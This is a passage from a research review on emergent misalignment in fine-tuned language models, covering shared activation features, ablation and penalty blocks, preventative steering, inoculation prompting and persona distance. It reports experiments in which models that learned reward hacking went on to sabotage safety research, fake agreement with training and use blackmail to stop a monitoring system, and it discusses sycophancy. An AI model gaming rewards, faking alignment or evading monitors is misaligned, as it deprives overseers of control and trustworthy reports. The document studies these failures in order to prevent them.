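Noise probably doesn't explain these results. To turn a similarity of 0.8 into −0.04, the insecure-code direction would have to be almost pure noise, but ablating a random direction in such a large space should have almost no effect. The rise could instead come from how ablation works. If the medical model's activations were (3, −2) and the insecure-code direction (0, 1), ablation would change them to (3, 0), the same as steering by 2 *towards* insecure-code misalignment. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle whether this happened, but it shows that a direction that carries misalignment in one model may not carry it in another. They conclude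 that a convergent direction may not exist in all settings, which seems right, though the convergence holds up well among datasets of advice and ordinary chat.

Different datasets could still use the same features in different proportions, which would give different average directions. Nadaf found some support for this in the model before any fine-tuning. He had it read the same text after the speaker was described as reckless and again after the speaker was described as careful, then found the main differences in its activations. For four topics, including code, these differences occupied overlapping sets of directions. On average, about half of one topic's set lay within another's, hundreds of times more than expected by chance.

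### The cost of avoiding a neighbour

Simple geometry shows when a block should allow the trained trait to change. As in the earlier spillover example, the trained trait has direction *d*₁ = (1, 0) and the untrained trait has direction *d*₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Moving along *d*₁ is the shortest way to strengthen the trained trait, and it raises the untrained trait by 60% as much.

To leave the second trait unchanged, the step must be at right angles to *d*₂. The direction (0.8, −0.6) qualifies, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. A step of length 1 in this direction raises the first trait by 0.8, so raising it by 1 takes a step of length 1.25, which ends at (1, −0.75). The model can still learn the first trait, but it has to move 25% further than it would if the second trait were free to change.

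For two directions with cosine similarity *c*, the step must be longer by a factor of

1 / √(1 − *c*²)

The more similar the two traits' directions are, the longer the step needed to raise the first trait without changing the second. A similarity of 0.2 adds only 2% to the step's length, 0.8 adds 67%, and 0.99 makes it about seven times as long. If the directions are identical, no such step exists, because anything that raises the first trait raises the second equally.

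Minegishi and colleagues measured similarities of at most 0.303 between insecure code and toxic text. If overlap of this size were the whole cause of emergent misalignment, blocking it should make the route that training takes only about 5% longer. Ordinary training doesn't take this longer route because the training loss has no term for the second trait.

When the shared direction is an upstream feature of both traits, the effect of blocking it depends on how the model produces the trained trait. If the model produces it entirely through that feature, blocking the feature stops both traits, as it would if their directions were identical. If the model can also learn the trained trait as a separate habit, that habit should remain after the block.

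### Removing or penalising features

Nadaf's block looks like the case of identical directions. It eliminated broad misalignment, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its score for this fell from 0.902 to zero. He cautions that this score uses the same alignment scale as the measure of broad misalignment, so anything that improved all the answers would automatically lower it. A model trained on harmless data under the same block learned its task fully, which suggests the block didn't prevent learning in general. The blocked directions distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, so even reckless advice on a single subject may depend on them.

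The block also has to act on the activations. In another run, Nadaf removed the same directions from the parameter updates but did not restrict the activations. Misalignment reached 26.6%, compared with 26.7% when nothing was blocked. Fine-tuning can evidently produce the misalignment without changing the parameters along those directions, so a direction shared in the activations isn't necessarily shared in the parameter updates.

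*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, a method that Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a similar block. They find candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions where activations vary most. They ablate these directions during fine-tuning, then test the model without the ablation, so any drop in misalignment comes from the trained parameters themselves. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the version using principal components cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. But a reduction in the untrained trait is evidence of decoupling only if the model has also learned the trained one.

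Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, measured both. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy trained to give bad financial advice and looked for features that could cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the copy. They kept 20 such features from one layer and fine-tuned the original again with a penalty on them. If a feature's activity is *z* in the model being trained and *z*₀ in the original, the penalty is

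λ × ReLU(*z* − *z*₀)²

where λ sets its weight. A rise from 1 to 3 costs 4λ, while a fall to 0.5 costs nothing. For features that grow weaker in misaligned models, the penalty applies to falls instead.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu took the features from financial advice and used them when training models on six other subjects, including code with security holes. At one value of λ, misaligned answers to general questions fell by an average of 93%. The models' success at the bad behaviour they were trained on fell by only about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because fine-tuning had changed them most, worked partly or not at all.

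This is close to what the shared-feature explanation predicts. The test is demanding because the behaviour that had to remain was itself harmful. The transfer from finance to code suggests that datasets can share a group of features even when their average directions differ, though Li and colleagues studied other, larger models.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the penalised one didn't prevent this. But replacing the penalised layer's activations with those of the original model eliminated the misalignment, so the signal was already present at that layer. They found new features there that could steer misalignment, and penalising these along with the original 20 kept the misalignment rate lower.

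The model therefore tended to become broadly misaligned through the 20 features, but it could also do so without them. Misalignment returned even though the training data doesn't require it and the model had already learned the narrow task. The ease-of-learning account can explain this if a general solution still fits the data slightly better than a narrow one, because continued training would then keep strengthening any part of the general solution that the penalty doesn't cover. Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return in a second pass through the data when he removed the directions completely, but this also suppressed the trained behaviour.

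Fine-tuning sometimes avoids the shared direction even when nothing blocks it. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using small adapters, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they trained all its parameters on the same data, only 0.3% were, and the activations moved slightly away from the misalignment direction. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the direction is a shortcut, and that a model relies on it less when it has more freedom to learn the task another way. But bad medical advice still caused broad misalignment when they trained all the parameters, so for some data the shared direction seems to be more than a shortcut.

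### Supplying the trait during training

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed *preventative steering*, which adds a persona vector, such as the one for "evil", to the model's activations during fine-tuning but not afterward. Anthropic explains that the added vector already supplies the shift that would help the model fit the bad data, so the parameters need to change less to produce it. The method limited the growth of unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU. Subtracting the vector after training reversed the changes but lowered MMLU scores.

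Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*) directly tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned what the fine-tuning data taught, which MMLU doesn't measure. They asked each fine-tuned model general questions and questions on its training subject. A good result is a low rate of misaligned answers to the general questions and an unchanged rate on the training subject.

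| Training data | General questions, ordinary training | General questions, with steering | Training subject, ordinary training | Training subject, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |

In the model trained on insecure code, the untrained trait almost disappeared and the trained one survived. In the model trained on harmful advice, much of the trained trait disappeared too. Each figure comes from a single run, and a different steering strength would change how much of each trait remained. Still, the pattern makes sense if harmful advice depends partly on the evil vector while insecure code depends mostly on a separate habit.

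Simple spillover has trouble explaining the result for code. Suppose the data requires the first trait in the geometric example to rise by 2. Adding (0.6, 0.8) during training supplies 0.6 of that, so the model learns a step of only 1.4 along *d*₁. Without the added vector, the first trait is up by 1.4 instead of 2 and the second by 0.84 instead of 1.2, so both increases are 30% smaller. An upstream feature fits better, because the added vector can replace the persona while the model still has to learn the coding habit. Spillover might still explain the result if misaligned answers appear only above a threshold, since they could then vanish before the feature behind them has returned to its old level.

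The same arithmetic predicts that steering away from a trait during training should backfire. If (0.6, 0.8) is subtracted, the model must then learn a step of 2.6, which leaves the second trait at 1.56. Drake and Eberstadt saw a similar effect. Steering away from the misalignment direction during training on bad medical advice raised misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50% in three separate training runs, while random directions caused no increase.

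Preventative steering also failed when Kaczér and colleagues trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised the model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% at low strength and fell to 38% at a higher strength. The model was supposed to learn from its own attempts, and the vector probably made those attempts worse.

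### Parameters shared by different harms

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for sharing among individual parameters. For each parameter *W*, they multiplied its value by the gradient of the loss *L* on harmful answers:

*I*(*W*) = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

Setting a parameter *W* to zero changes the loss by roughly −*I*(*W*). If *I*(*W*) is −0.02, removing the parameter raises the loss by about 0.02 and so makes the harmful answers less likely. The researchers removed the parameters that most supported harmful answers, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks.

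Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. Removing parameters identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. So producing different kinds of harmful content seems to rely on a common mechanism that is largely separate from understanding harm.

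Emergent misalignment has a different mechanism, however. Removing these parameters before fine-tuning on bad advice didn't prevent broad misalignment in the same way, so Orgad and colleagues repeated the search with answers from models that had already become misaligned. Removing the parameters found this way before fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment, while removing random parameters did not. Parameters found from one subject often worked for another. The models still learned to give bad advice on the training subject.

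This result supports a shared cause that is partly separate from the trained behaviour. It also rules out the simpler explanation that fine-tuning produces emergent misalignment just by switching on a general ability to produce harmful content. But the experiment covered only medicine, finance and extreme sports, so it doesn't test whether the same parameters matter for insecure code.

### Why blocking doesn't refute text correlations

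The text-correlation explanation also predicts that a good block should work. If a model learns about the Assistant by inferring its character, it must represent that character internally, and a block can remove that representation.

In the earlier worked example, five insecure answers made a malicious programmer by far the most likely type and raised the expected rate of harmful advice to 27%. If a block keeps the probability of a malicious programmer at zero, the same five answers make a careless programmer almost certain, and the expected rate of harmful advice stays at 0.1%. The Assistant still shows the trained trait, writing insecure code 30% of the time, compared with 57% without the block.

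Blocking a shared feature can't show where it came from, because the outcome would be the same if the feature had nothing to do with text. But if blocking a few features stops the traits from moving together, that is evidence against the idea that the model links traits through many separate associations.

Assistant training may also create some of the shared features. Orgad and colleagues found that the parameters for harmful content were easier to separate from other abilities in models with safety training than in their base models. In the Olmo 3 series, separation that didn't depend on refusals appeared only once training used pairs of better and worse answers. These findings concern harmful content rather than emergent misalignment, but Nadaf also extracted his directions from a model that had already been through assistant training, and he leaves open whether they came from pretraining.

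Researchers could separate these possibilities by blocking the shared feature in models pretrained on different versions of the text. In the proposed experiment with thrift and a dry sense of humour, one model's pretraining text links the two traits positively. Training that model to be thrifty should raise its chance of dry humour from 50% to 80%. If the text created a shared feature, blocking that feature should keep the chance near 50%. If thrift training also changed humour in the model whose text didn't link the traits, and blocking a shared feature prevented the change, that feature would have to come from something other than the correlation.

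## Training one trait without the other

Suppose a developer wants to train trait A without changing trait B, which usually moves with it. The right method depends on why the two move together.

| Why A and B move together | What should train A alone | What would count against this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in text often have both | Examples or prompts in which A is no longer evidence of B | B still rises when A has an innocent explanation |
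| The model uses a shared feature that doesn't come from text | An update that avoids the feature | B still rises when training can't strengthen the feature |
| The text created a shared feature | Either method, and a change of prompt should also reduce movement along the feature | A new prompt stops B from rising, but the model moves just as far along the feature |

Changing the prompt could also separate the traits if they share an internal feature. Prompts alter activations, so when a prompt already turns the shared feature on, there is less pressure during training to strengthen it. A prompt that works is therefore weak evidence for text correlations unless we also know which prompts work and what they change inside the model.

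### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan and colleagues used their maths answers in capitalised Spanish to test inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted trait during training only. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 later answered unrelated prompts in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals. The separation was imperfect, because inoculating against Spanish also reduced GPT-4.1's use of capitals, though not Qwen2.5-7B's.

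Emergent misalignment is a better test, because the second trait isn't in the training data. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art. The models still showed the narrow behaviour when the instruction was removed, but they were much less misaligned elsewhere than models trained without it. For the insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code also reduced misalignment, but a similar one that mentioned code and not errors did not.

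Marks and colleagues explain this the same way they explain the educational control, by arguing that following an instruction is weak evidence of a model's motives. But an instruction to be evil probably also activates an "evil" feature, much as preventative steering does. Prompts that excuse the behaviour test the explanation better, because they don't tell the model to be malicious.

The best evidence on excuses comes from *reward hacking*, earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to hack coding tasks through reinforcement learning went on to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their training. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still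 hacked but didn't develop the wider misalignment. This change to the prompt was the most reliable remedy the team tested.

Jose and Stastny found the same result in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The models that learned to hack did so almost every time by the end of training and became more misaligned, but those trained with an excusing prompt scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to hack. This result supports the first row of the table. However, they cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

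### What inoculation costs

In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured whether models still learned the wanted skill. They used four tasks whose training data taught both a wanted and an unwanted behaviour.

| Model | Wanted | Unwanted | Effect of the prompts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B base | Correct Python code | Code that passes only the visible test | More correct code, less cheating |
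| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for any review that mentions ambiance | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Less agreement, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
| Qwen2-7B base | Persuasive replies on Reddit | Harassment | Less harassment, slightly more persuasive replies |

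Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four measurable cases. The exceptions are hard to explain. On the divisor task, for example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In two of the six models, inoculation also made the model more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour when asked.

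The unwanted trait can also return when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those 90 examples. Inoculating it by adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts nearly eliminated this in nine of ten runs. But including the same instruction at test time raised the rate to almost 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought back the Hitler persona in a substantial share of answers.

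Inference about a character doesn't explain that last result, because someone told never to adopt an unexpected character has less reason to adopt one. The model must have tied the persona partly to the wording of the instruction. This tie was weaker when the model had written its own training answers. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt, then asked it Betley's questions with the same prompt. About 22% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training data, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had. When GPT-4.1 had written the data, prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect.

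### Changing the association beforehand

If pretraining text links reward hacking to malice, a developer might try to change that link before training, without changing the prompts. Jose and Stastny fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. Afterwards, the model praised reward hacking, maintained this view in debate, and rated its own hacks more favourably.

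After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the documents was more misaligned than one trained without them. On a scale from 0 to 1, runs with the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents had already raised the score somewhat before any hacking, mostly on a test where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. They also made the model learn to hack sooner, but in both groups the models that learned to hack ended up doing so nearly all the time, so extra practice at hacking is unlikely to explain the difference in misalignment.

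Documents worked much better for creating a link. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Learning to hack had no meaningful effect on the original model's ethical reasoning, but it made the model trained on these documents give many more consequentialist reasons. They cite a similar result from Chloe Li and colleagues, whose documents linked certain cheese preferences to pro-American values, so that training a model on one then changed the other.

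These two results come close to the experiment with thrift and dry humour proposed earlier, and they show that text can make previously unrelated traits move together. But the documents state the link outright, while ordinary text mostly implies it through how characters behave.

The failure to break a link is harder to interpret. Jose and Stastny suggest that a few hundred million tokens can't override what a model learned from hundreds of billions or trillions. If so, the text-correlation explanation could still be right, but developers can't easily use it after pretraining. The documents may also have strengthened the old link by discussing reward hacking and AI safety together so often. Or they may have changed what the model says about hacking without changing the features that hacking activates. Comparing those features before and after training on the documents would help distinguish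 these possibilities, as would repeating the experiment in more than one model.

### One mechanism or two

Inoculation prompting and preventative steering look alike, since both supply the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared what they do to the training signal. For activations *h*, a loss *L* and a persona vector *v*, they measured

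*C* = cos(−∂*L*/∂*h*, *v*)

The first term is the direction in which training pushes the activations. Training pushes the model towards the trait if *C* is positive and away from it if *C* is negative.

A simplified example shows how a prompt and an added vector could affect training differently. Suppose that fitting some evil answers takes an activation of 2 along *v*, and that the loss is half the squared distance from 2. An ordinary model starts at 0, so its loss is 2 and training pushes the activation up with a strength of 2. A prompt that raises the activation to 1.8 reduces the loss to 0.02 and the upward push to 0.2. Adding 5 units of *v* overshoots by 3, so the loss rises to 4.5 and training pushes the activation down with a strength of 3.

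Grant and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly evil answers.

| | No defence | Inoculation prompting | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* at the start of training | 0.0122 | 0.0023 | −0.0214 |
| Loss on the evil answers before training | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| Shift along the evil vector after training | +5.7 | +2.2 | −7.0 |
| Evil score after training, out of 100 | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |

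The inoculated model moved less than half as far along the evil vector as the undefended one. The third row of the table of predictions requires this result, but it could also be a by-product, since a model that gives fewer evil answers will probably have activations that lie less along the evil vector. So the researchers removed the part of the gradient along that vector in shorter training runs. This weakened preventative steering, raising the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, but made no difference to inoculation, where the scores were 1.2 and 1.1.

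The two methods also had different effects on a model that was already evil. When Grant and colleagues trained such a model on more evil answers, preventative steering left its evil score 61 points lower than undefended training did, while inoculation left it only 0.7 points lower. The Bayesian account predicts the inoculation result. If a prompt makes the answers equally likely from every character, they give no evidence about which character the Assistant is, so an Assistant that was probably malicious stays that way. However, inoculating with the same prompt every time, rather than drawing from a set of three, slightly reduced a milder existing trait, so the account doesn't fit perfectly.

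The two remedies therefore probably work by different mechanisms. Preventative steering works partly by pushing the model away from the trait's direction, while inoculation mostly removes the pressure on the model to change. Inoculation could still act through a shared feature, because a persona vector is only one estimated direction and the prompts changed the gradient along many others. Even without either remedy, removing the push along the evil vector barely slowed the learning of the trait. Nadaf found a similar result when he removed directions from the parameter updates but not from the activations.

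Neither method was very selective. After training on a version of the data with every answer in capitals, the model trained without either method wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 54.8% with inoculation and 50.8% with preventative steering. Grant and colleagues had chosen settings at which the two methods reduced the use of capitals by similar amounts. Stronger settings stopped the evil trait almost completely, but the models then failed to learn to write in capitals. The training data also contained evil answers, so these experiments test how to avoid copying a trait more than how to avoid entanglement.

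### Distance from the default persona

Inoculation might also work for the simpler reason that "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is very unlike the model's ordinary prompt, and what a model learns in an unusual context may not carry over to other contexts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training should then have widespread effects only if it changes the default persona rather than a local one.

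The study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each behaviour, it trained 15 versions of each model, each with a different system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. It defined narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A model that reward hacks 70% of the time under its training prompt and 10% of the time under others has a narrowness of 60 points.

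Before fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activations from those under the default prompt. Behaviours generalised more narrowly when this distance was larger, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. Changing this distance also changed how narrowly behaviours generalised. In one test, they first trained a model to respond to a "playful mentor" prompt as it would to the default one. When the model then learned reward hacking under the mentor prompt, the narrowness was about zero, compared with 18.5 points without the first step.

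This evidence concerns one behaviour spreading to other prompts, so it doesn't show that training far from the default persona keeps a second trait from changing. It does suggest that some of inoculation's success comes from the distance between the training prompt and the default persona. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, random sentences and neutral instructions gave almost no protection against evil, while the protection from prompts about sycophancy ranged from very little to a great deal. If distance explains this, the sycophancy prompts furthest from the default should have protected best, and a prompt for a harmless but unusual character should also protect.

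Zhao and colleagues also tested a penalty that keeps the model's answers under the default prompt close to its original ones, similar to the KL penalty that Soligo and colleagues used to find a narrow solution. Zhao's team trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on coding problems with an exploitable grader. Ordinary training produced reward hacking in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the test prompt. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its accuracy gains. With inoculation, the rate was 23% to 45%.

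That comparison is somewhat unfair to inoculation, because in MacDiarmid's and Jose and Stastny's experiments it let the models hack and only stopped the hacking from spreading to other traits. But the comparison does show that inoculation doesn't reliably confine the trained behaviour to its context.

### Pairing a trait with the opposite of its companion

Showing A alongside the opposite of B also makes A poor evidence of B. In the earlier worked example, the probability that the Assistant was malicious was 0.91 after five insecure answers. Adding ten harmless answers to innocent questions would cut it to 0.23, and adding twenty would cut it to under 0.01.

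Dubiński and colleagues ran a similar test, fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful answers to ordinary questions. Even when code made up 90% of the data, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to Betley's questions and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, so the separation held on new questions. It failed when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which raised the rates to 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% code in the data, the rates with that prompt were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

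Like the fish recipes, the mixture did not rule out another character, an Assistant that is malicious only around code. Pairing the traits within a single answer should make that character fit the data less well, because no feature of the prompt then predicts which trait will appear. *Story Imprinting* varied pairings within characters in this way, but with arbitrary habits in stories about people.

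### Warmth and sycophancy

A developer may want a warmer assistant that doesn't agree with users' mistakes. Friendly replies to users who are right could come from either a kind teacher or a flatterer. In an example with invented numbers, the Assistant starts as a neutral expert with probability 0.9, a kind teacher with probability 0.05, and a flatterer with probability 0.05.

| | Neutral expert | Kind teacher | Flatterer |
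|---|---|---|---|
| Replies warmly | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Agrees with a mistake | 5% | 10% | 90% |

The Assistant at first agrees with 9.5% of users' mistakes. After three warm replies to users who are right, the kind teacher and the flatterer are equally likely, at 49% each, and the Assistant agrees with 49% of mistakes. If the three users are wrong instead and the Assistant warmly corrects each of them, the kind teacher has a probability of 97%, and the Assistant agrees with 10% of mistakes, almost the same as at first.

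If correlations in pretraining text explain why the traits move together, the developer should write replies that are both warm and blunt about errors, covering many subjects and kinds of user. The alternative is inoculation, in which the training prompt asks for the trait the model should not learn. Here the prompt should ask for agreement, perhaps by telling the model to endorse whatever the user believes, because asking for warmth would keep the model from becoming warm.

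In the divisor task from Wichers and colleagues, the user's answer in the training data was always right and the assistant always praised it. Training with prompts that asked for praise reduced later praise but mostly left agreement with wrong answers unchanged or higher. Prompts that told the model the user was correct reduced that agreement. Praise and agreement can evidently change independently, at least in a model with 2 billion parameters. But the training data contained both, so the model could have learned to copy each separately. As a benchmark, Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on data in which the assistant sometimes corrects the user. A test of training a model to be warm but blunt would need such data and a measure of warmth.

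If warmth and sycophancy share a feature, the developer could keep the original friendly replies and block or supply the sycophancy direction during training. This requires a sycophancy direction that doesn't also carry warmth, which has proved hard to find. The choice of direction also matters. Grant and colleagues found that an evil vector gave some protection against learning sycophancy, reducing the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2, while a sycophancy vector of the same strength reduced the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4. So even if a sycophancy vector protects against warmth, a developer can't assume that a warmth vector would protect against sycophancy.

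Training on warm corrections is the more practical remedy, but it is a poor test of the explanations because it directly trains the model not to be sycophantic. A more informative test would be to train only on friendly replies to users who are right, and compare three versions of the training: ordinary, with a prompt that requests agreement, and with the sycophancy feature blocked. Some test questions should resemble the training prompts, because other attempts to separate traits have failed on such questions.

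If the prompt makes the original model agree with mistakes but doesn't stop training from increasing sycophancy, that would be evidence against the text-correlation explanation. If the model becomes warm with the feature blocked and still becomes more sycophantic, that feature doesn't link the two traits. If the prompt prevents the sycophancy but the model moves just as far along the feature as in ordinary training, the text must affect sycophancy through something other than that feature.
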